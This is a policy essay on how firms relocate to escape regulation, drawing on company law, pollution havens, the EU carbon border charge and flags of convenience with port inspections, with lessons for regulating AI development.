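# Moving risky research and production abroad to avoid regulation: precedents and their lessons for AI

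## What is regulatory arbitrage by relocation, and how can a state respond?

Regulatory arbitrage by relocation is the practice of moving an activity, a legal seat or a registration to another country so that a stricter rule no longer applies. A laboratory can move its experiments, a company can reincorporate, and a shipowner can register a vessel under a foreign flag and keep sailing the same routes. Lawyers and economists have argued about the practice for more than a century, mostly over company charters, pollution and banking, and now also over artificial intelligence. In January 2025, an American executive order rescinded several earlier AI safety measures. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who model AI regulation as a game between governments and companies, describe the order as a possible invitation for companies to shift operations to the United States.

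A country with a strict rule faces two risks, leakage and erosion. Leakage is the share of a regulated activity that continues abroad after a rule tightens at home. Erosion happens when the home rule is weakened, is repealed or loses practical force because those it regulates have left or threatened to leave. Either can happen without the other. Half an industry can leave while the rule stays in force for everyone who remains, and a legislature can weaken a rule because it believed a threat that no company would have carried out.

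### Relocation, evasion and ordinary business moves

Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, finds little agreement on what the term "regulatory arbitrage" covers and traces its spread from discussions of offshore finance in the era of deregulation. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, reports a distinction between jurisdictional arbitrage, which exploits differences between the laws of different places, and categorical arbitrage, which exploits the legal label on an activity. The ride-hailing company Uber used categorical arbitrage when it classed its drivers as contractors instead of employees. Relocation is jurisdictional arbitrage, and the file-sharing program Kazaa is a very clear example. Its founders set it up in the Netherlands, faced litigation there, and sold the application to a company incorporated in Vanuatu, a Pacific island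 state that had no copyright law.

Evasion means breaking a rule that still applies and trying not to get caught. Uber, for example, used a software tool called Greyball to show suspected officials a fake version of its app so that they could not book rides and gather evidence. A firm that relocates, by contrast, can do so openly, because if the move works, the rule no longer applies to it. One legal scholar coined the word "avoision" for cases that fall between the two. A company that moves its legal seat while its staff and customers stay put may well be one of them.

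It is harder to establish why a company moved than whether the move was legal. Companies also move for cheap electricity, low wages or good engineers, and a move that would have happened anyway doesn't show the rule's effect. Pollman asks why there isn't more regulatory arbitrage, given how many differences between laws companies could exploit. Much of the answer is that a company can't leave a strict rule behind without also leaving the local talent, nearby investors and other laws it liked. This would explain why technology companies keep expanding in San Francisco, New York and Seattle, even though these are among the most expensive places they could choose. Judging whether a rule caused a particular move therefore requires establishing what the company would have done if the rule had not changed. The timing of the move helps, as does a comparison with similar firms that the rule doesn't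 cover.

### Five hooks

To keep applying its rules to a person or company that moves abroad, a state needs a hook, meaning a fact that still ties them to its law, such as where they act, where they sell or what nationality they hold. There are five main hooks.

- **Territory.** A territorial rule applies only to what people do inside the state's borders. A limit on what a factory may release from its smokestack is a typical case.
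- **Market access.** A market-access hook binds anyone who sells or operates in the state's market, wherever they did the work. A carmaker with all its plants in Japan must still meet California's emission limits to sell cars in California.
- **Nationality.** A nationality hook follows a state's citizens, residents or companies when they act abroad. An American who moves to Lisbon must generally still file an American tax return.
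- **Funding.** A funding hook is a condition attached to public money that binds the recipient and its partners abroad. A health agency can pay for a study on condition that the foreign laboratory sharing the grant follows the agency's safety rules.
- **Inputs.** An input hook is control over something the activity cannot do without. The United States has since 2022 required licences to export many advanced AI chips to China, which limits what developers there can train.

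Of these bases for regulation, territory is the only one a firm can escape simply by moving abroad. It can escape the others with more effort, by giving up the market, reincorporating, refusing the grant or finding another supplier.

### The race to the bottom

If states could regulate only what happens on their own territory, strict countries would have good reason to worry about losing business to laxer ones. The classic American example is company law. A company chartered in any one state could do business in all the others, so states competed for charter fees by relaxing their requirements. In 1933, Justice Louis Brandeis described the result as a race "not of diligence but of laxity". Delaware won, and scholars later used "the Delaware effect" to describe similar contests elsewhere, including between countries (Vogel and Kagan, *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, 2002).

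Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, describes competition between states to attract industry as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. Suppose two identical states both set their pollution standards at seven on a ten-point scale, the best level for each. State Two cuts its standard to attract factories from State One, which cuts its own to win them back. They end up at four, with as many factories as before, the same wages and taxes, and dirtier air. Neither can return to seven alone without losing factories, so the usual remedy is a common minimum imposed on both. American child labour laws followed this pattern. Northern states hesitated to pass stricter laws for fear that factories would move South, and the solution was a federal minimum, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1941.

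The legal scholar Richard Revesz argued that laxer rules can be efficient, because competing states will allow more pollution only as long as their residents value the extra wages more than the clean air they lose. Swire replies that this holds only if officials can measure costs and benefits accurately, if they faithfully serve their residents, and if no pollution crosses the state line. The last assumption matters most for dangerous research. A country that hosts a risky laboratory gets all of the jobs but bears only part of the risk, so even a perfectly run government would set its standard too low for the world as a whole.

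Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, explain that such a race occurs only if firms migrate in response to differences in regulation and governments shape their rules to influence that migration. Their survey of labour, environmental, corporate and banking rules finds that both conditions hold only in rare circumstances. Vogel and Kagan reach a similar view, but they also discuss what other scholars call political drag, where a government may keep a rule weaker than its voters want because it fears losing business, even if the fear is groundless. This would be erosion without leakage, and it is very hard to measure because nobody can observe the stricter law that a government decided not to write.

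### How a large market can pull standards up

David Vogel's book *Trading Up* (1995) described the opposite dynamic, which he called the California effect. Firms that export to a large, strict market have to meet its standards. Once they have paid to retool, they have reason to favour the same standards at home, where the burden would fall on competitors who haven't. Car emissions are the leading example. In 1970 Congress let California set stricter limits than the rest of the country. It raised the national standard to California's level in 1990, and in 1994 twelve eastern states moved to adopt California's next, tougher standards.

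The evidence beyond that example is reasonably good but patchy. Holzinger and Sommerer (2011) studied environmental standards in 24 countries from 1970 to 2005 and found a clear race to the top. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* reports evidence that developing countries' car exports to stricter markets are associated with tighter emission standards at home. However, *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) examines the cost of American states' pollution controls between 1977 and 1994 and finds that California's lead played at best a minor role. Cars may be an unusually favourable case.

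Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, extends the idea to the European Union, and Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, lists five conditions under which one jurisdiction's rule becomes a global standard. The market must be large relative to the exporter's alternatives. American carmakers could ignore the EU's rules on recyclable car parts because they sold virtually no cars there, but Japanese and Korean firms could not. The regulator also needs the capacity to enforce its rules, including the power to exclude offenders from the market, and the political will to make them strict.

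The fourth condition, which bears most directly on relocation, is that the target must be inelastic, meaning unable to move. European consumers stay in Europe whatever the EU does about food safety, but capital and ship registrations can leave. Finally, the firm's product or conduct must be hard to divide between markets. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, the deal could not go ahead anywhere, although American authorities had already cleared it, because two companies cannot merge on only one continent. By contrast, a multinational can easily follow European law on working hours in Europe and looser law elsewhere, so the European rule does not spread.

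### A decision rule

These arguments fit into one inequality. In the simplest model that Swire describes, a firm relocates when moving costs less than it saves on compliance. Bradford's account adds the value of the market it would forfeit, and a rule that follows the firm abroad adds a possible penalty. A firm moves if

C > R + L + pF

where C is the compliance cost saved, R the cost of moving, L the home-market profit lost by not complying, p the chance that the home state catches and punishes the firm, and F the size of the penalty. Suppose, with invented figures in millions of dollars, that compliance costs 100 and moving costs 30.

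| Rule | C | R | L | pF | R + L + pF | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial | 100 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | Moves, gains 70 |
| Market access, L = 400 | 100 | 30 | 400 | 0 | 430 | Stays |
| Nationality, F = 300, p = 0.3 | 100 | 30 | 0 | 90 | 120 | Stays |
| Nationality, F = 300, p = 0.1 | 100 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 60 | Moves, gains 40 |

The market-access rule works here by a wide margin, since any L above 70 would have kept the firm at home. The nationality rule is more fragile because it works only while p, the chance of punishment, stays above about 23 percent (70 divided by 300). If p were 10 percent, the penalty would have to exceed 700 to have the same effect. Moving the work abroad tends to lower p, because home inspectors have no right of entry there.

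The other two hooks also add to the cost of leaving, so R includes a forfeited grant or a denied shipment of chips, along with the lost talent and investors that Pollman describes. If a denied input has no substitute, R becomes so large that the other terms in the sum hardly matter.

The firm in the second row may still move if it can split its production. Suppose 60 of the 100 in compliance costs come from goods it sells in other countries. If it can keep a compliant line for home customers and move only the rest, it saves 60, pays at most 30 to move, and loses no home sales, so it moves. A firm may also decide that a market isn't worth the cost of complying. Lancieri and colleagues count withdrawal as a standard response to regulation and cite Google and Meta, which pulled out of China rather than comply with its censorship laws.

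The inequality is crude because it leaves out reputation and executives' wish to live somewhere pleasant, and because it assumes that firms know p, when they mostly guess it.

### Harm from the product and harm from the work

A state can protect children from a toy with toxic paint by testing the toy and banning its sale, wherever it was made. But these controls don't directly address harm from production or research itself. Smoke from a foreign toy factory, or a virus that escapes from a foreign laboratory, can cross the border and injure people who never bought anything.

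Swire argues that the California effect is largely confined to products, because a state can inspect them within its own borders. California can measure exhaust emissions from cars on its own roads. To enforce a smokestack limit on a factory in Nevada, it would need inspectors there, which would cost more and require Nevada's permission. A ban or tariff on the factory's goods would also face challenges under trade law and suspicion that its real purpose was to protect Californian producers.

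Governments sometimes extend a market rule to cover the work behind the product. The EU required airlines landing at its airports to hold emission permits for the whole flight, although much of it could be outside EU airspace. According to a figure Bradford cites, only nine percent of the emissions on a flight from San Francisco to London occur in EU airspace. The requirement was legally neat, but other governments objected, and the EU soon suspended it for intercontinental flights.

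A more basic limit is that a sales rule doesn't bind anyone who isn't selling. Josephson, in *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Bradford's later observation that the EU can refuse a substandard product far more easily than it can police people who never enter its market. A laboratory working on dangerous pathogens may have no product to refuse. For an AI developer, a sales rule can cover a chatbot that harms its users with bad medical advice, but a model that the company runs only on its own computers could cause damage before anyone has bought access to it. Josephson puts the chance that a Californian rule triggered by the computing power used in training would spread beyond the state at about 20 percent, against about 80 percent for a rule on training data. These are one author's estimates, but part of the reasoning is sound, because a developer could make a separate,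 less-trained version of the model for California, which makes the product divisible.

### Three questions for every case

Any reported case of relocation raises three questions: whether the rule caused the move, whether the rule weakened at home, and which of the home state's remaining legal powers, if any, limited the damage.

Amazon's delivery drones, which Pollman discusses, are a small test case. After announcing the service in 2013, Amazon moved its drone research and development to Canada, near the American border, and to Britain. The American aviation regulator had restrictive rules and long waits for test permits, which very likely caused the move. In 2018 Congress ordered the regulator to take a more permissive approach. That looks like erosion, but the National Academies of Sciences had also rebuked the regulator for holding back progress, and it is hard to say how much Amazon's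 departure contributed. The regulator still had a hook, because it kept its authority over any drone that delivers parcels in American airspace, wherever the company developed it. It had no authority over the test flights abroad, which shifted the risk of a prototype falling on someone to Canada and Britain.

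## How often do firms move abroad when rules at home tighten?

Cases like Amazon's drone tests don't show how common relocation is, because firms that stay put rarely make the news. Polluting industries offer better evidence. The United States sharply tightened its rules on factory emissions in 1970, some industries paid far more to comply than others, and official statistics tracked trade and foreign investment for decades afterwards. Economists who used such records to study thousands of firms found that tighter rules push some production abroad, but usually a small share of it.

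### The pollution-haven hypothesis

The pollution-haven hypothesis is that dirty industry will migrate to countries with weak environmental law. Taylor's *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis* traces the debate to the early 1990s, when the North American Free Trade Agreement put firms in the United States and Canada into direct competition with firms in Mexico, where pollution rules were laxer. Critics of the agreement pointed to the poor environmental record of Mexico's maquiladora region, a belt of export factories near the American border, and predicted an environmental disaster.

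The pollution-haven effect is the claim that a stricter rule makes home producers somewhat less competitive, so some production shifts abroad. The pollution-haven hypothesis is a stronger claim, that polluting industries will concentrate in countries with lax rules as trade gets cheaper. The effect can exist even if the hypothesis is false, because ore deposits, wages and ports may matter much more than pollution rules to where an industry settles. Most recent research finds the effect, but there is no clear evidence for the hypothesis.

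### Why simple comparisons mislead

Early studies mostly found no sign that tighter rules push firms abroad. Many of them compared industries or countries at a single moment, and *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2006) shows how such comparisons can mislead. It examines American trade with Mexico and Canada in about 130 manufacturing industries. The United States imported relatively clean goods from Mexico and relatively dirty ones from Canada, although Canada's rules were presumably stricter, which is the opposite of what one would expect if strict rules drove dirty production away. This is probably because Canada is rich in natural resources, which are dirty to process, while Mexico had plenty of labour for fairly clean assembly work.

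The contradiction disappears in the data on changes over time. The industries whose compliance costs rose most between 1977 and 1986 also had the largest increases in net imports (imports minus exports) from both countries, although only the Canadian difference is statistically significant in this simple comparison.

Departures also distort the usual measure of regulatory strictness, an industry's spending on pollution control as a share of its output. Suppose, with invented figures, that an industry has ten plants of equal size. Nine spend 1 percent of output on pollution control and one dirty plant spends 11 percent, so the average is 2 percent. A stricter rule then raises spending at the nine to 1.5 percent and drives the dirty plant abroad. The average falls to 1.5 percent while imports rise, and a researcher relying on it would wrongly conclude that regulation had become cheaper.

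Finally, including industries that can't easily move lowers the average effect. Cement costs so much to ship that manufacturers have to stay near their customers, whatever the rules. A study that pools cement with goods that firms could make almost anywhere may find no overall effect, even if the makers of those other goods are leaving quickly.

### How much production moves

To get around the first two problems, Levinson and Taylor used the fact that American states set much of the country's environmental policy. If incomes or other industries' pollution changed in the states where an industry was concentrated, the rules it faced also changed, for reasons that had little to do with its own trade. They estimated that a 1 percent rise in an industry's compliance costs increased its net imports by about 0.4 percent from Mexico and 0.6 percent from Canada. For the average industry, rising compliance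 costs accounted for about 10 percent of the growth in trade over the decade.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the method fails one standard statistical check on its assumptions. A simpler calculation gives smaller effects in the same direction. Costs rose much more than average in a few industries, such as petroleum refining and primary metals. Even by the simpler calculation, regulation added about $302 million a year to net imports from Canada in the 20 industries where costs rose most, while total trade in those industries grew by $595 million. Levinson and Taylor warn that estimates from average industries may not hold for these extreme ones.

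Imports can rise without any firm moving, because foreign competitors may have sold more. *Pollution Havens* (2022) cites four studies, including Levinson and Taylor's, that all find stricter American policy increases net imports, but notes that none of them examines the policy's effect on production or pollution abroad.

Hanna (2006), in *U.S. Environmental Regulation and FDI*, gets closer to actual relocation by following 2,235 American multinationals from 1966 to 1999. Under the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970, each county had to meet national limits for four pollutants. If a county failed, polluting plants there came under strict controls, while existing plants in counties that passed were essentially free of them. Two firms in the same industry could therefore face very different rules, depending on where their plants were. Comparing such firms removes the influence of oil shocks, trade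 agreements and other events that affect a whole industry. Hanna could also compare a firm with itself as counties went in and out of compliance, which controls for lasting differences between firms, such as their size or production technology.

The average level of regulation increased a multinational's foreign assets in a polluting industry by 5.3 percent and its foreign output by 9 percent. The increase in foreign assets equaled only about 0.6 percent of the assets these firms held at home in polluting industries. The growth seems to have come from plants the firms already had. Regulation had no detectable effect on whether a firm started a new foreign investment or on how many countries it invested in. Large firms accounted for most of the response, and heavily regulated firms did not shift their foreign investment towards poorer countries.

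Hanna describes these figures as a lower bound, because a firm could also avoid the rules by moving to a cleaner American county, which a uniform national rule would prevent. But the sample leaves out firms that never produced abroad, so American manufacturers as a whole probably responded less.

Neither study shows what happened to total pollution. *Exporting Pollution* (Ben-David, Yang and colleagues, 2020) examines this using emissions reports from 1,970 large public companies based in 48 countries, from 2008 to 2015. Companies from countries with rules stricter by one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely countries vary, emitted 29 percent less carbon dioxide at home and up to 43 percent more abroad, but about 14 percent less in total.

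These percentages are compatible because most emissions start out at home. If a company emits 80 units at home and 20 abroad, a 29 percent cut at home removes about 23 units and a 43 percent increase abroad adds about 9, so the total falls by roughly 15 percent. In this example, leakage cancels a bit more than a third of the domestic cut. When Ben-David and colleagues include emissions from outsourced work, for which the data are poor, the overall reduction shrinks by half.

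The companies reported their own emissions and the results are correlations, so this is weaker evidence of causation than Hanna's. It is still relevant to the race to the bottom, because companies shifted emissions abroad when their home country tightened its rules, but there was no sign that a foreign country attracted emissions by loosening its own. An earlier version, Ben-David, Jang and colleagues (2018), also reported that relaxing the rules at home did not change where companies emitted, though this result deserves less weight because the later version's introduction no longer lists it. If it holds, a government that weakens a rule to win industry back may end up with the weaker rule and no more industry.

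### Which firms move

Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2003), in *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, tested what makes an industry mobile, using data on 382 American manufacturing industries from 1978 to 1992. Across all the industries, a 20 percent rise in compliance costs was associated with a rise of less than 1 percent in net imports, too small to distinguish from zero. But net imports from developing countries did rise with compliance costs. This is compatible with Hanna's finding that multinationals did not favour poorer countries, because independent local producers could have supplied the extra goods.

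They then measured three possible obstacles to moving: the cost of shipping the product, the value of an industry's buildings relative to its sales, and how tightly its firms cluster in one place. Industries near the mobile end of all three scales were about eight times as responsive to compliance costs as those near the immobile end. The value of buildings mattered most, and it was the only obstacle that remained statistically significant when they tested all three together. Relative to sales, it is high for cement works, flat-glass factories and pulp mills, and low for book publishers and bicycle makers.

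Ederington and colleagues found no support for the expectation that firms leave more readily when compliance makes up a large share of their costs. Industries with high compliance costs were, if anything, less responsive than others, and the difference mostly vanished once the study accounted for how easily each industry could move. The dirtiest industries tend to have the plants that are most expensive to abandon. Ben-David and colleagues, by contrast, found that the foreign emissions of companies in pollution-intensive industries were twice as sensitive to home rules as those of other companies. The two results may be compatible, since the multinationals in the later study could often use facilities they already had abroad, and high compliance costs probably matter much less to a firm with nowhere ready to go.

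### From factories to dangerous research

Applying these percentages to a laboratory that wants to run a forbidden experiment would be risky, because the rules in these studies mostly made production somewhat more expensive. Hanna cites an estimate that environmental compliance made up about 2 percent of American industry's total production costs. Under a ban, the saving from moving (the C in the decision rule) becomes the entire value of the project.

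Averages are also the wrong measure when a few projects pose most of the danger. Moving 0.6 percent of an industry's assets abroad changes the smog at home very little. One laboratory in 200 is about the same share, but it could be the one with the most dangerous pathogen, and its move would barely affect the results of a statistical study of thousands of firms.

The findings on mobility are probably more useful than the percentages. Research is more mobile than cement because its results cost almost nothing to ship. The need for fixed plant varies a lot, since a high-containment laboratory is expensive to replace while a software project can run on rented computers. Hanna's results also suggest looking at existing foreign branches and partners before new laboratories on remote islands. Ederington and colleagues argue that the same reasoning should apply to any change in regulation, but they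 left tests on labour and safety rules to later work. Dangerous research is even further from the industries they studied.

### The EU's carbon border charge

Carbon leakage occurs when climate rules push emissions abroad, where a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet just as much. In the EU's carbon market, companies must hold permits for their emissions, but the EU gave many permits away to protect industry from competitors in countries with lower carbon costs. The EU thus weakened its own rule slightly because it feared that factories would leave.

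The Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) should gradually replace those free permits. It is meant to make foreign producers face the same carbon costs as European ones when they sell in the EU, according to the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism*. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. Importers must buy certificates for the emissions from making these goods, but can deduct any carbon price the producer has already paid abroad.

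If making a tonne of steel releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide and the EU carbon price is €80 a tonne, the importer owes €160 for each tonne of steel once the charge applies in full. If the producer has already paid €20 per tonne of carbon dioxide in its own country, the importer owes €120. A steelmaker that leaves the EU therefore saves nothing on carbon for steel it sells back there, although it still escapes the charge on sales elsewhere.

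The deduction also gives other governments a reason to price carbon themselves, because they can then collect money that would otherwise go to the EU. The European Commission has now set the detailed rules, which explicitly recognise Turkey's carbon market (Haas, 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*).

The EU's carbon charge on imports uses access to the EU market to regulate how goods are made as well as the goods themselves. To apply it, the EU needs reliable emissions figures from foreign factories. The Brussels Times' *EU prepares for stricter carbon checks on imports with new guidance* (2026) describes a system in which accredited verifiers check the reports of foreign plants that make the covered goods. The charge works only for listed goods that cross the border, so it would not cover emissions from relocated bitcoin mining, for instance.

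A manufacturer can also avoid a charge on steel alone by making the finished article abroad from cheaper, dirtier steel and importing that. On 1 December 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to partly close this loophole by extending the charge to 417 products further down the supply chain from January 2028. The deal still needs formal adoption and includes an emergency brake for price spikes (Silva, 2026, *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*).

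India and South Africa have repeatedly criticised the EU for imposing its carbon border charge unilaterally, according to the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026), and many critics consider it unfair to apply Europe's carbon price to poorer countries that are still industrialising.

It is too early to say whether the charge reduces leakage. It has been fully in force since January 2026, but certificates for that year's imports go on sale only in February 2027, so importers have not paid yet. The closest evidence concerns the older carbon market. Klement (2026), in *The impact of emissions trading schemes on trade*, summarises research by Angelo de Santis and colleagues, who found that imports from within the EU rose as the market was rolled out, even though it made European production more expensive. Klement argues that common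 rules saved firms more, by reducing paperwork and other trade barriers, than the carbon price added to their costs. That is plausible, but more trade within Europe doesn't rule out leakage, because imports from outside could have risen as well.

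## Did flags of convenience weaken shipping rules, and did port inspections restore them?

A cement works can hardly be moved, but a shipowner can put a ship under another country's law by changing its registration. R, the cost of moving in the decision rule, is therefore little more than a registration fee. Most of the world's merchant tonnage now sails under a flag of convenience, meaning that it is registered in a country with which the owner has little real connection. Traditional shipping nations responded partly by relaxing their own rules. Inspections in foreign ports have since restored much of the lost control over safety, but less over working conditions and less still over who pays when a ship does harm.

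### How a ship gets its nationality

No country governs the high seas, so international law makes each ship answer to the country that registers it, the flag state. That country's law on safety, labour and pollution applies on board wherever the ship sails. The flag state must ensure that the ship is seaworthy, its crew hold proper certificates and it follows the treaties the country has joined. Vuillemey (2020), in *Evading Corporate Responsibilities*, gives the example of a Greek-owned ship that is legally Liberian even though it has no Liberian crew and never visits Liberia.

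The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but it doesn't define the link or penalise a state that ignores it. A country that suspects a flag state of neglecting a ship can report the facts to that state, which must then investigate.

In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea further weakened the requirement of a genuine link between a ship and its flag state. Guinea had seized the *Saiga*, a tanker flying the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and argued that the ship had no genuine link with that country. The tribunal held that the requirement is meant to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively, and that other states cannot use it to challenge a ship's registration. A 1986 UN treaty would have set firmer conditions on ownership and crews, but too few countries ratified it for it to take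 effect.

An open registry accepts foreign-owned ships with few conditions. A country needs very little maritime administration of its own to run one. Companies in the United States, for instance, manage the registries of Liberia and the Marshall Islands.

### The growth of open registries

American shipowners were early users of flags of convenience. In 1922 two American passenger liners switched to Panama's flag, which let them serve alcohol during Prohibition. Liberia opened its registry in 1948 with help from a former American secretary of state. That same year, according to Lloyd's List's *Why governments are turning up the heat on flag states*, the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), which represents transport unions, launched a campaign against flags of convenience.

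At the start of 2026, ships registered in Liberia had a carrying capacity of 447 million deadweight tons, followed by Panama with 350 million and the Marshall Islands with 318 million, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport*. Together, the three registries held about 45 percent of the world total. The largest shipowning countries are Greece, China and Japan. Greek companies own 397 million tons, but only 789 ships sail under the Greek flag, according to *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* by the German shipping institute ISL.

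The share of the fleet under flags of convenience depends on which countries are counted. Using the ITF's list of 35, Vuillemey finds that the share rose from 30.4 percent of tonnage in 1980 to 55.1 percent in 2019. Adding 15 other open registries raises those figures to 42.2 and 75.4 percent. On this broader count, the share rose most for container ships, from 19.6 to 82.3 percent.

Some of this growth could have come from Norwegian or British firms losing business to rivals that had always used Panama's flag. To test for that, Vuillemey tracked 1,715 ships month by month from the day they entered service. All were over 50,000 gross tons and left service between 2000 and 2019. Comparing each ship and each owner with itself over time, Vuillemey found that use of flags of convenience was 12 to 13 percentage points higher in the 2010s than before 1990. Owners were therefore changing flags,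 although this accounts for less than half of the overall growth.

The evidence on why shipowners reflag is decent but not very precise. Ships were more likely to switch to a flag of convenience when freight rates were low, a result that was statistically significant in three of four versions of the test. When a company lost a ship at sea, which usually strains its finances, it became more likely to reflag its other ships within three months. That effect is only weakly significant, and the shift to flags of convenience in particular disappears under the broader definition of those flags.

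Both results suggest that owners reflag to cut costs. They don't show how much of the saving comes from laxer safety rules, because an owner who changes flag usually also gets lower taxes and cheaper crews. Lloyd's List, a trade paper that has long supported open registries, emphasizes the tax advantages.

### What the traditional shipping nations gave up

Norway opened a second register, the Norwegian International Ship Register, in 1987, and Denmark and Germany followed over the next two years. Ships on these registers keep the national flag, but their owners can pay foreign sailors at the sailors' home-country rates. In 1993 the European Court of Justice heard a case about a German shipping company that wanted to hire Filipino sailors for less than German pay. The court rejected the argument that allowing this was unlawful state aid by Germany.

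Several governments also replaced the normal tax on shipping profits with a tonnage tax, which is based on a ship's size rather than its earnings. Under the rates Britain introduced in 2000, a ship of 50,000 net tons was taxed as if it made a profit of £129 a day, or about £47,000 a year. With corporation tax at 30 percent, its owner owed about £14,000 a year, even if the ship had earned millions.

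The second registers are an unusually clear case of rules being eroded, since governments openly meant to keep ships or win them back, and many ships had already left. But the registers relaxed rules on pay and nationality much more than rules on safety, and Norwegian and Danish ships still do very well in European port inspections.

In the United States, it was the courts that decided how far labour law could follow American owners to foreign flags. *Lauritzen v. Larsen* (1953) concerned a Danish sailor who joined a Danish ship in New York, suffered an injury in Havana harbour and sued under an American law that lets seafarers claim damages from their employers. The Supreme Court listed seven relevant contacts:

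- the place of the accident
- the ship's flag
- the sailor's nationality or home
- the shipowner's nationality
- the place where the sailor signed his contract
- whether he could realistically sue abroad
- the law of the court hearing the case

The Court gave most weight to the flag, and almost every other factor also favored Danish law, so the sailor lost. But the Court noted that American judges had sometimes disregarded a nominal foreign registration to hold American owners to American law. It did the same in *Hellenic Lines v. Rhoditis* (1970), allowing a Greek sailor from a Greek-flagged ship to sue because the owner ran the business from the United States.

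The Court refused to weigh contacts in this way in a dispute about union rights. In *McCulloch v. Sociedad Nacional de Marineros de Honduras* (1963), American labour officials had ordered a union election among Honduran crews. Their ships belonged to a Honduran subsidiary of the United Fruit Company, an American business, and traded regularly with American ports. The Court held that American labour relations law did not cover the crews. Weighing contacts would have required American officials to examine the internal affairs of foreign ships and risked diplomatic conflict, and the Court would not assume that Congress wanted this unless Congress clearly said so. An American company could therefore avoid American collective bargaining law by using a foreign flag and a foreign crew, even on ships that served the American market.

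### How port state control works

A ship registered outside its owner's country still has to enter ports to earn money, and the countries whose ports it enters can inspect and detain it. This is called port state control. In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged supertanker belonging to an American oil group, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tonnes of crude oil. Eight North Sea countries had just agreed to check working conditions on ships in their ports, and the disaster created pressure for a much broader agreement. In 1982 fourteen European countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, or Paris MoU. It now has 27 active members, including Canada and two countries with large open registries, Malta and Cyprus.

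Before a ship arrives, a shared database gives it a risk profile based on its type, age and inspection record and on the performance of its flag, its managing company and the body that certifies it. High-risk ships face an inspection about every six months, while low-risk ships may go two or three years without one. Inspectors start with the certificates and the general condition of the ship, and look more closely if they see signs of trouble. They can give the owner a deadline to fix a minor defect, but they detain a ship that is clearly unsafe to sail. A ship that is detained several times, sails despite a detention order or fails to go to an agreed repair yard can be banned from ports throughout the region.

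In 2025 inspectors carried out 16,474 inspections and found defects in 60 percent of them, according to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). They detained ships in 688 cases, or 4.18 percent of inspections, and issued 19 bans.

The Paris MoU also publishes white, grey and black lists of flags based on three years of inspections. Its formula tests whether a flag's detention rate differs from 7 percent by more than chance would explain. If N is the number of inspections and p is 0.07, a flag goes on the black list when its detentions exceed

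Np + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(Np(1 − p))

and on the white list when they fall below

Np − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(Np(1 − p)).

Panama had 5,731 inspections from 2023 to 2025, so a 7 percent rate would have meant about 401 detentions. The formula allows a margin of about 32 either way, which puts the white-list limit at 369. Panama had 338 detentions, so it is on the white list that the Paris MoU (2026) published for the year from July 2026. These are the results for some of the flags:

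| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The standard for the white list is lenient. Panama qualified even though its detention rate was above the average of about 4 percent over these years. But a ship can qualify as low-risk only if its flag is on the list, so if a registry lets its standards slip, its customers will lose time in port. This gives open registries some reason to compete on quality as well as price.

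Port inspections also cover more than most market-access rules do, because a ship, unlike a foreign factory, brings its engines, crew and living quarters into port, where inspectors can see them.

### Did inspections make ships safer?

The world fleet lost more than 200 ships a year in the early 1990s but only a few dozen a year recently, even as flags of convenience became more common. Better navigation equipment, double hulls and stricter international standards probably explain much of the improvement, so the trend alone is weak evidence about whether port inspections worked.

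Knapp and Franses (2007), in *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections*, tried to isolate the effect of port inspections with logistic regression, a method for estimating how several factors change the probability of an event. Their data covered about 183,000 inspections and 11,000 casualties, the industry's term for accidents at sea. Inspections had a measurable effect on the probability of very serious casualties, such as the loss of a ship or a death, but not of less serious ones. This is encouraging, but inspectors choose ships that are riskier than average, and the model can correct for this only as far as the data capture what makes those ships risky.

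Shipowners defend open registries largely by citing the registries' inspection records. The International Chamber of Shipping, the shipowners' main trade association, rates flags on 19 criteria, including port inspections and treaty ratification. The five largest open registries (the Bahamas, Liberia, Malta, the Marshall Islands and Panama) each had at most one negative mark in its latest table, according to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026). The chamber sees nothing inherently unusual in an owner and a flag being in different countries, but its *Shipping Industry Flag State Performance Table 2022/2023* also urged owners to examine whether a flag state has enough substance before using it.

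This defence is mostly right about the safety of the large registries. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands accounted for 35 percent of Paris MoU inspections from 2023 to 2025 and 39 percent of detentions, which is close to proportionate. The ten flags on the black list accounted for 5 percent of inspections but 20 percent of detentions. Panama's detention rate is still more than four times Norway's, although some of that gap may arise because they register different kinds of ships. In 2025, inspectors detained general cargo ships in 6.8 percent of inspections and container ships in 2 percent.

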